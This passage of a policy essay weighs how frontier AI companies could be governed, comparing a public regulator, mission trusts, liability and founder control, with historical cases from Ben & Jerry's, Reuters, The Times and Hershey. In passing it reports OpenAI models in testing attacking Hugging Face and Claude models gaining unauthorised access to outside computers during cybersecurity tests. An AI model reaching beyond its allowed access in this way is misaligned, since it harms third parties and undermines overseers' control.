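A committee that voted only on releases would also have missed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because the models responsible were still in testing. The committee would need authority over models that companies use internally, as in Thomas's design, and regular information about research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a policy group, proposes that companies send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their AI research and disclose any important change within four business days.

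### Whether public appointees would know enough

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so the usual objection to public directors is that they would either defer to the company's experts or overrule them without understanding the issue. Thomas replies that governors do not need to be eminent scientists. In his design, technical staff write the rules and examiners run the tests. Governors approve rules and settle disputes, which takes judgment and a willingness to challenge people. An industry-funded body could also pay its staff about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn.

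This mostly answers the worry about staff, but tests of frontier models are unreliable. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out that models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, and that a certificate provides little information about a system that changes after its test. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They suggest certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and acknowledging that confidence in early results is only provisional.

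Nguyen and colleagues also compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only outside money for deciding what "safe" means. This conflicts with Thomas's plan to let the industry help write the rules because it knows the most. Nguyen and colleagues' approach seems better for the basic standards, where a company gains most from a lenient definition, but industry staff could still help design the tests.

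### Whether the government would favour some companies

Lenders might see a company with a federal charter and presidential appointees on its board as part of the government, much as they saw the federally chartered mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If they assumed that the government would rescue an AI company, they might charge it less interest than its rivals. In a hypothetical case, a rate 0.4 percentage points lower on $100 billion of debt would save the company $400 million a year. AI companies need so much money that even a small discount would matter.

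Congress could avoid favouring one company by requiring every company above the threshold to hold a charter. The leading companies as a group would still have an advantage over newcomers, which is close to the complaint that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk made to Trump. Vice President JD Vance likewise said that companies' requests for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". The objectors also had commercial reasons to oppose the body, but their worry about who would run it was fair.

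Thomas proposes that the member companies elect the industry's governors together, so that no company has a guaranteed seat, and that the supervisor set the membership threshold. He argues that joining would cost a startup little compared with training a frontier model. That is plausible for fees and paperwork but not for delays, because a small company that had to wait 30 days could lose its lead over a larger one that had already released a model.

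### Secrets, and who can be held to account

Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. Tests of frontier AI could show exactly how to attack a power grid or make a pathogen more dangerous. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Thomas adds that the SEC, which Bessent's plan named as supervisor, lacks the security clearances and technical staff to assess such threats. He also notes that foreign companies could not take part in the most sensitive tests, and he would require them to follow the rules without giving them a vote.

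Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing an unclassified rating for each model, giving the company detailed findings in confidence, and classifying only the dangerous specifics. A small group with security clearances could pass on intelligence about threats without letting spy agencies write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

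The arrangement seems workable, but it weakens the argument for public control. Unlike the Federal Reserve, a committee on AI releases might have to keep the most important reasons for its votes secret, so voters could not easily tell a careful decision from a political favour.

An industry body faces a version of this objection even without secrets. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier argument in the same newspaper that self-regulatory organisations are opaque private bodies exercising powers that belong to government. It still defends one for AI, on the grounds that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for the technology.

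Returning the power to a government agency creates the opposite problem. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits because a regulator would answer to the White House. Thomas avoids this by giving the protected seats to a private board whose members no President can remove. But the more a board is protected from the President, the less say elected officials have over who sits on it. The President appoints the Federal Reserve's governors, who are protected from removal, but the Supreme Court might not allow the same arrangement for a public board that regulates AI.

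## The case for ordinary control with regulation from outside

Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and the governors of an AI Reserve Bank would all have power over companies whose investors did not choose them. Sceptics think this is a mistake even when the mission is good. They would let a frontier AI company answer to its owners like any other business, and protect the public through legislators, regulators, courts and auditors.

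### How guardians can damage their own mission

The usual complaint about mission guardians is that investors, founders and staff will wear them down until they do too little. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure, so a company cannot pay guardians according to how well they serve it.
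2. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning that they act for others who cannot dismiss them.
3. A decision that costs investors billions costs the guardians little or nothing.
4. Investors, employees and business partners do bear the cost, and they can fight back by suing, selling or leaving.
5. The fight can leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

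Fried and Reiter give two examples. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors tried to stop ice cream sales in Israeli-controlled territories, and the parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. At OpenAI, most of the directors who tried to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their seats when the attempt failed, and several researchers who worried about safety later left.

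Two cases are very few, and the OpenAI one is the weaker. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be if its board had never challenged Altman. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under "normal directors", accountable to people with money at stake. They are probably right, but such directors would also have been less likely to confront Altman over safety. OpenAI's nonprofit control also gave two attorneys general the leverage to demand safety conditions in 2025, which they would not have had over an ordinary company. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

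Fried and Reiter worry about future guardians, whom nobody can predict, but do not claim that guardians always fail. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about two decades without open conflict, and Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the events of 2023. "You have to look beyond who are the people there now," Fried told Gioino for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

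### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's Foundation because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to work mainly as a threat. Trustees who know that investors can end the Trust will avoid decisions that nearly all investors would hate, but can still influence the company in smaller ways.

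Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave investors a second safeguard. Certain board decisions could require the consent of either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. Four Trust directors on a board of seven make up only 57 percent, so they could not have made those decisions alone. An unpublished agreement listed the decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much power this took from the Trust.

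OpenAI's investors have much less protection. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

The obvious reply is that a guardian whom investors can remove may never act when it matters. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They answer that investors would probably not use the override when humanity was really in danger, if only because they would fear public criticism or government intervention.

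That answer assumes that investors would recognise the danger in time. Take the hypothetical release described earlier, where a disaster would destroy the company and do even more harm to outsiders. With the same sums at stake, whether the release is worthwhile depends on the chance of disaster:

- **Below about 3 percent:** the release is worth more, on average, than it costs everyone together.
- **Between about 3 and 12 percent:** stockholders gain on average, but outsiders lose more than stockholders gain.
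- **Above about 12 percent:** stockholders lose on average too, so they have their own reason to wait.

The public most needs a guardian in the middle range, where investors have a financial reason to remove one. If trustees put the chance of disaster at 8 percent and investors put it at 2 percent, the investors could sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable. Even if the trustees were right, a delay would prevent nothing in 92 cases out of 100.

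Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic's listing, which may have given the founders a veto over any use of the override.

### How money and talent pull companies back

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, doubts that any structure inside a company can resist the profit motive for long. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), he argues that AI companies need enormous sums and that the investors who provide them will want influence in return. Altman has said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025).

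A charter could strictly forbid a company to put profit first, but Tallarita thinks this would fail, according to Matteo Gatti's review of Tallarita's work in Jotwell, an online law journal. Investors would fund rivals with looser rules, so the strict company would fall behind. Its employees could also take their knowledge elsewhere. When Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues in 2023, it stood to get much of what made OpenAI valuable without paying OpenAI's stockholders.

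A contract also cannot settle in advance whom to hire as chief executive or how to weigh safety against money in a situation nobody has foreseen. The board must keep that discretion, and someone must make sure the board uses it to serve the mission. Tallarita wrote in 2024 that state attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to do this for nonprofits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later won conditions from OpenAI, so he was too pessimistic about whether they would act, but it is still unclear how closely they can monitor the company.

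Tallarita borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how it works. Suppose a company has a million small stockholders, each with one share worth $100, and a buyer offers $110 because it plans to cut the company's safety work. Many holders may prefer a careful company, but one share in a million will almost never decide the outcome, so most sell and make $10. A board that expects such an offer may cut the safety work itself, to raise the share price and keep control.

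Buyers cannot take over OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, because buying ordinary shares does not give them control of the board. The Harvard chapter argues that the pressure now comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits. Employees and suppliers both helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic gave Google and Amazon shares that carry almost no votes, but still depends on both companies for computing power.

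Research output offers weak evidence of drift. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that business incentives increasingly shape what leading AI companies study. Only 4 percent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, which have guardians, and Google DeepMind, which does not. But the figure for academic papers was only 6 percent, so the profit motive probably explains only a small part of the neglect.

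Tallarita would still try to improve companies from inside. He wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts, and to give outsiders the power and a reason to enforce the mission. He also wants directors who see the risks differently from the people building the models, and ways to make safety profitable. But he considers these measures transitional. If an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He therefore wants governments to impose legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

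### Liability, audit and disclosure

The alternative is an ordinary company whose owners choose the board, operating under laws that make harm expensive. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong takes this view, according to a summary by Delfineo (2026). He expects AI companies to put profit before safety like any other business, and wants legislators to emphasise liability so that investors have money at stake when something goes wrong.

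Liability can work well for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a release has a 90 percent chance of earning the company $20 billion and a 10 percent chance of doing $300 billion of damage to outsiders. On average, stockholders gain $18 billion from the release if the company does not have to pay for the damage, but lose $12 billion if it does, which gives the board a good reason to wait.

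Liability would make no difference in the larger example, where the disaster destroys the company anyway and leaves nothing to collect. Congress could make stockholders liable for more than they invested, as it does for the banks that own the Reserve Banks. If stockholders owed another $1.5 trillion after the disaster, their average gain of $30 billion would become an average loss of $120 billion. But collecting that much from pension funds and small savers would be very hard, and the rule would deter many of them from owning the shares.

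The blogger aritang, in *WSJ Opinion*, describes the economist Roland Fryer's proposal to combine liability with audits. Companies could either give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter regulation, or keep their secrets and pay the full social cost of any harm, even if they had not been careless. A safe company would choose the audit because it had nothing to hide, and the auditor would catch a risky company that pretended to be safe. The idea is clever, but it assumes that companies know how risky they are, and OpenAI allegedly failed to notice its own models' attack on Hugging Face.

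Disclosure could help regulators and investors spot problems earlier, but companies volunteer little. *Unmitigated* (2026) found that 32 percent of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and estimated the figure for the largest 1,000 at 62 percent. Companies mostly mentioned operational problems such as discrimination and said almost nothing about the risks that experts judged most severe, including concentration of power. Most of these companies do not build frontier models, but those that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Climate reporting improved once it had common frameworks and legal mandates, and the study recommends that companies likewise report AI risks against a standard list.

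The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The scope of this requirement depends on a single definition, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes that scope as legally uncertain.

In the United States, the federal plan for a regulator stalled and the accord that replaced it is voluntary, so the sceptics' alternative is about as incomplete as the guardians they criticise. Fried and Reiter themselves acknowledge that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology, and that guardians inside companies could therefore have social benefits. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, treats the two approaches as complementary. His *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a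 Better Future* (2025) argues that society's experience with earlier risky technologies should shape the rules both inside and outside AI companies.

### Whether shareholders would demand safety

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks AI companies' stock market listings could strengthen political support for outside regulation. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, Zhang argues that the public has not united behind AI safety rules partly because safety failures cost most people nothing directly. Once their savings and pensions include AI shares, an accident, lawsuit or investigation could cost them money.

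Zhang bases the proposal on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and many listed companies must also have an independent auditor verify those controls. Zhang would apply similar rules to an AI company's most important safety controls.

Such an audit might catch problems like those Anthropic has had. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Investigations attributed the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and the partner, and to their failure to set up or secure the test environments properly. An auditor could check who was responsible for isolating a model from the internet without understanding how the model thinks.

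Shareholders' interest in safety has limits, however. They would support controls that cost the company less than the accidents they prevent. In the middle range of the earlier example they would still favour the release, because outsiders would bear most of the damage. A pension fund that owned shares across the whole economy would suffer some of that damage through its other investments, but under *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* a company's directors need not protect those investments.

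Investors also need some way to make directors listen. At Anthropic they cannot outvote the founders, so unhappy shareholders' main options are to sell their shares, sue or lobby for stricter laws. Shareholders at several of its largest competitors are in much the same position.

### Companies that founders control

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI.

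Supporters say founder control lets leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Unlike a guardian, founders usually have much of their own wealth in the company, so they bear part of the cost of their mistakes. They can also act quickly, without seeking a trust's agreement, which Fried told Gioino can "throw sand in the gears".

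Founder control also blocks the kind of takeover that worried Hart and Zingales, who suggested unequal voting shares as one way for a founder to keep a company responsible. Zuckerberg could hold back a dangerous Meta model without fearing that investors would replace him. The public would also know whom to blame if he released it.

But the founder could just as easily release the model against his safety staff's advice, and neither the other shareholders nor a trust could overrule him. He decides how long to test, whom to put on the board and whether to keep earlier promises. Others can influence those choices only through the law, through public criticism, or by leaving as customers or staff.

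Some people who saw OpenAI's guardians fail have since started companies without them. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines, and Gioino reports that neither company adopted a guardian structure. Sutskever's choice is notable because he had voted to dismiss Altman and seen how little the board could do with its legal power. But founders have another reason to avoid guardians, who could dismiss them.

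DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to add protection after giving up ownership. According to Tallarita, the company sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced AI. Its managers later sought more independence through proposals that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

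By August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work, several engineers feared that the remaining separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. As far as is publicly known, no charter provision guarantees that autonomy, so it lasts only as long as Alphabet's leaders want it to.

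xAI did start with a formal public commitment, as Musk set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. Fan and Nguyen, who compared the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, write that concerns about AI safety motivated the choice. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

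xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports. It publicized the change so little that a year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form.

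## Whether guardians keep their power when owners object

The positions first differ on whether a guardian can keep its power when the company's owners object. Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has faced that test under its present rules. Outside AI, the best evidence comes from an ice cream maker, a chocolate company and several news organisations.

### The board that Ben & Jerry's kept after its sale

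Ben & Jerry's is an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. To buy the company in 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to a board that it would not control. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever filled two of the 11 seats and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of them asked for it.

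The agreement then divided up the running of the company:

- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably found the step inconsistent with the brand.
- Unilever had the finances, operations and everything else the agreement did not mention. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting the board, and the staff answered to that person.

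Unilever's lawyers knew that they had agreed to a permanent arrangement. Ronald Soiefer, then its chief counsel, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's quote him in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing they made with the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

For about 20 years, the directors and Unilever settled their differences in private, though the directors considered suing at times. They say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008 and resisted cheaper ingredients.

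### The 2021 decision and the 2022 override

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Avi Zinger, who had held the Israeli licence since the 1980s, kept selling there because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

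The announcement also said that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that line against the board's wishes, and the board complained to NBC News. The board had authority over the brand, but the people who ran the website worked for the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the subject was within the board's role. Fried and Reiter think it was not, because the company's listed priorities were matters like sustainability, charity and farming, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". The board said it was doing exactly what the agreement called for. The agreement let the mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history, so each side had some wording to rely on.

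In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the board and settled a lawsuit by Zinger, giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed. They settled in December for $5 million for human rights groups, and Unilever later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The board won promises worth about $25 million, some of which it says Unilever has not kept, but it did not reverse the transfer.

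### How much the dispute cost Unilever

Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8 percent in the week after the announcement and more than a fifth over six months, which took $20 billion to $26 billion off its value. Fried and Reiter put the early loss at almost $10 billion. They mention that Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time, but do not separate the effect of the results from that of the announcement.

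The dates allow a rough estimate of the boycott's effect on Unilever's share price. The announcement came on a Monday. That Thursday, Unilever warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins, and its shares fell by as much as 6 percent. The company was worth about $150 billion, so the 8 percent fall over the week came to about $12 billion, of which about $9 billion was on Thursday. That leaves some $3 billion for everything else that week, including the boycott and ordinary market movements. The boycott's effect could be larger, since some investors may have sold on Thursday because of it, but it could also be close to zero.

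The six-month figure is an even worse guide, because the shares dropped sharply again in January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's £50 billion attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The failed bid also helps explain why chief executive Alan Jope announced his retirement later that year, although activist investor Nelson Peltz had privately urged him to end the boycott.

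State pension funds added to the political pressure on Unilever more than they hurt it financially. At least half a dozen states, including New York, Florida and Texas, sold their Unilever holdings, which Gioino puts at almost $1 billion. Those holdings were less than 1 percent of the company, and other investors bought the shares. A lawsuit by investors who said Unilever should have told them about the boycott sooner failed, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

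The dispute still hurt Unilever, bringing lawsuits in two countries, criticism from senators and years of distraction over a small part of its business. But most of the fall in the company's value probably had other causes. Fried and Reiter's claim that the guardians defeated their own purpose is much better supported than the claim that the guardians cost investors many billions.

### How the owners replaced the directors

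The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking the brand's statements about Gaza and its donations to groups they had chosen. An arbitrator had already found Unilever's refusal of the first donations reasonable. The chief executive, David Stever, left in 2025. The directors say Unilever forced him out for cooperating with them, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Unilever also stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the company's foundation and said the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

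That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. New bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others ineligible. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the directors call it a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules.

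The agreement barred anyone from removing the directors without their consent, but it apparently did not bar the owner from declaring them ineligible.

The directors then got little help from the court. *The Rolling Cone*, a newsletter that campaigns for them, says that in spring 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel thought Unilever had probably breached the agreement, but declined to stop the new board from meeting. In August he dismissed most of the case. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on the company's behalf. The directors can still sue in their own names over the new eligibility rules and the missing payments.

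Ben & Jerry's had only one stockholder, so there were no minority investors to take up the case instead. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that mission-driven subsidiaries generally have this weakness, and that a parent that owns all the stock should owe them duties of its own.

Days after the ruling, the company appointed three independent directors with experience in civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Co-founder Ben Cohen says the appointments were improper. A company spokesperson says they follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation plans to suspend its work at the end of December unless it wins in court. Magnum says it remains committed to funding the foundation, and that it and Unilever have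 paid $60 million so far (Just Food, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Ben & Jerry's sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026 (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The brand still speaks out on politics, and this summer it promoted a flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" (Food Processing, 2026, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*). Some of the mission has survived, but the brand's owner, Magnum, now decides which causes are safe to support. Co-founders Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield would like to move the company into employee ownership. Magnum says it is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

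### Reuters: a veto that became a bargaining position

When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, its owners set up the Reuters Founders Share Company to protect its independence and freedom from bias. The trustees of that company held a single share that could outvote all the others if anyone tried to take control of Reuters. Reuters' articles of association also barred any investor from holding 15 percent or more of its shares.

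In 2007, the Canadian information company Thomson offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own roughly 53 percent of the merged business, which the Founders Share existed to prevent. The trustees could have refused, but they agreed to make an exception for Woodbridge. In return, the whole merged company adopted the Reuters principles and issued a new Founders Share. The deal closed in April 2008.

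I find it more plausible that the Reuters trustees held firm than that they gave way to the first serious buyer, since they got lasting commitments from Thomson, which needed their consent. The share still exists, and Woodbridge still has to respect the principles to keep its exemption. But nobody can know what the trustees would have done if Thomson had refused. The shareholders wanted to sell, so the trustees did not have to fight them. The case therefore shows that a veto has bargaining value, but not that trustees would use it against determined owners.

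In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold a majority stake in the financial data business that paid for much of the newsroom. The new owners agreed to pay Reuters News at least $325 million a year for 30 years, so that the news service would not depend on either company's goodwill.

### The Times and Dow Jones: editors who left anyway

Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The British government approved the sale without a full competition inquiry, on conditions that went into the newspapers' articles of association. The conditions barred Murdoch from appointing or dismissing an editor without the approval of a majority of the independent national directors, and from telling editors what to print.

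Within a year Murdoch had fallen out with Harold Evans, the editor of The Times. In March 1982 he asked Evans to resign. Evans held out for about a week and then did so, which meant the directors never had to vote on his dismissal. An owner who controls an editor's budget and colleagues can make the job unbearable without formally dismissing the editor.

Around the same time, Murdoch's company moved the newspapers' titles from the subsidiary that the directors protected to that subsidiary's parent, but reversed the move after it became public. Unilever did something similar 40 years later, when it transferred Ben & Jerry's Israeli rights to Zinger, and nobody made it undo the transfer.

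The directors did resist once. When the company chose John Witherow to edit The Times in January 2013, they withheld their approval, partly because they feared a merger of the two papers. Witherow worked as acting editor for about eight months, until they confirmed him that autumn. In 2022 the government released the company from the undertakings altogether.

Murdoch made a similar promise when his News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for about $5 billion in 2007. The Bancroft family, which held most of the votes, worried about the paper's independence, so News Corporation agreed to a special committee of five outsiders who had to approve the hiring and dismissal of the top editors. The committee could go to court and publish its objections in the Journal.

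Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the deal closed. The committee learned of his resignation only after he had agreed to go, and complained that the company should have told it earlier. It then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson. The committee had a right to sue, but it had little basis for a suit once the editor it was meant to protect had accepted terms and left.

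### The Scott Trust: no owners to object

The Scott Trust avoids these fights because it owns the Guardian outright. John Scott set it up in 1936 to keep the newspaper independent, and the trust became a company with the same purpose in 2008. It appoints the editor and has no outside investors to pay. In 1966 the chairman of the newspaper company explored a merger with The Times. The editor objected, the chairman of the trust supported him, and the merger did not happen.

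The trust also has an endowment of about £1.3 billion, which came largely from selling other businesses. If the Guardian lost £30 million a year, the endowment could cover it for more than 40 years, even with no investment income. Journalists went on strike in December 2024 over the sale of The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, but the trust sold it anyway. A drawback of protecting the trustees so well is that no one outside the trust could overrule them.

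Fried and Reiter set such companies aside for the same reason, and mention Patagonia and Mozilla as other companies controlled by mission entities without investors. Frontier AI companies cannot easily do the same because they need more money than a newspaper, which can run on a billion pounds. OpenAI gave up its purely nonprofit form because donations could not pay for its computing power.

### Hershey: the state against the trustees

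Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for poor children. The trust has about 80 percent of the votes and appoints every director. In July 2002 it decided to sell the company. More than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock, and the trustees thought it imprudent to depend so heavily on one company.

The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale in September, and the price fell back to $65.00. Ten of the 17 trustees left within months, and the state passed a law that requires trustees in this position to consider the community before they sell.

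Milton Hershey's trust kept control of the company only because a public official, Fisher, would not let it give that control away. Philanthropy Roundtable, which speaks for donors, objects in *Milton Hershey's Trust* to Fisher's argument that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", and says he used it to turn basic principles of trust law upside down. The objection is fair, since Hershey had left his money to a school, not a town. But few others could have intervened. In a separate dispute, a court held that the school's own alumni association had no standing to challenge the trust, according to Capital Research Center's *Milton's Bittersweet Legacy*.

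Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They used an event study, which compares a share's price movement with the movement predicted from the rest of the market. Capital Research Center mistakenly says that the school's endowment lost the whole amount. The trust owned a little under a third of the shares, so its part of the loss would be between $800 million and $900 million.

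The estimate covers only stockholders, not workers or the town. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that stopping the sale also left society as a whole worse off, which would be wrong if the sale would have done enough local damage. If a buyer had cut 3,000 local jobs, an invented figure, each lost job would have had to cost the community $900,000 to cancel out the shareholders' gain. That seems unlikely, so they are probably right that stopping the sale did more harm than good, although a higher bid can also partly reflect a buyer paying too much.

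The refusal has lasted. Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, the company's board turned it down, and Mondelez withdrew two months later.

### Whether only three companies have tried this

Gioino reports that only three companies have ever given guardians the power to override investors in a for-profit business: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter make nearly the same claim in their abstract but are more careful in the paper itself, where they say that, as far as they can tell, these are the only companies whose guardians had a mission that everyone understood from the start to be sharply at odds with investors' interests.

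Guardians could overrule outside owners before Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's. Reuters had public shareholders and a share that could outvote them 16 years earlier. The guardians at The Times and Dow Jones could also overrule an owner on a few questions, much as the Ben & Jerry's board could. Foundations in Denmark and Germany control large companies with outside investors too, though Fried and Reiter exclude the ones they examine because those foundations depend on the companies' profits.

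The narrow version depends on what counts as "sharply". Reuters' customers pay for unbiased news, so its mission usually helps its business. But a veto over takeovers can cost shareholders a large premium, as Hershey's did. Fried and Reiter call the Hershey trust's aims "highly aligned" with investors' interests, yet a public official acting in the name of the trust's charitable purpose cost those investors billions.

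Their definition also leaves out companies where guardians and owners seldom fight, so it is not surprising that two of the remaining three had a crisis. This may still be the right group to study for AI, because the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic could one day require them to give up enormous profits.

### What the surviving guardians had

| Guardian | Where its power came from | Its own money? | What happened |
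|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | A contract with the owner | No | The owner went around it, then replaced it |
| Reuters trustees | One share with decisive votes | No | They kept the veto and agreed to a large exception |
| Times directors | Articles and government conditions | No | The owner got the editors it wanted, and the conditions ended in 2022 |
| Dow Jones committee | A contract with the owner | No | The editor it protected left within months |
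| Scott Trust | Full ownership | Yes | It kept control |
| Hershey trust | Most of the votes | Yes | It kept control, after the state stopped it from selling |

The guardians who kept full control had their own votes and money. Those who could only approve or block certain decisions usually lost, even when that power was clear. A narrow mandate helped the Reuters trustees, who had to answer a simple question about who could own the company, but not the directors of The Times, whose question was just as simple. Standing to sue did little for the Dow Jones committee, though lacking it badly hurt the Ben & Jerry's directors.

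Public enforcement has had mixed results. Pennsylvania's attorney general acted firmly, perhaps partly to win votes. The British government imposed conditions on Murdoch but released his company from them four decades later. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI could change their minds in the same way.

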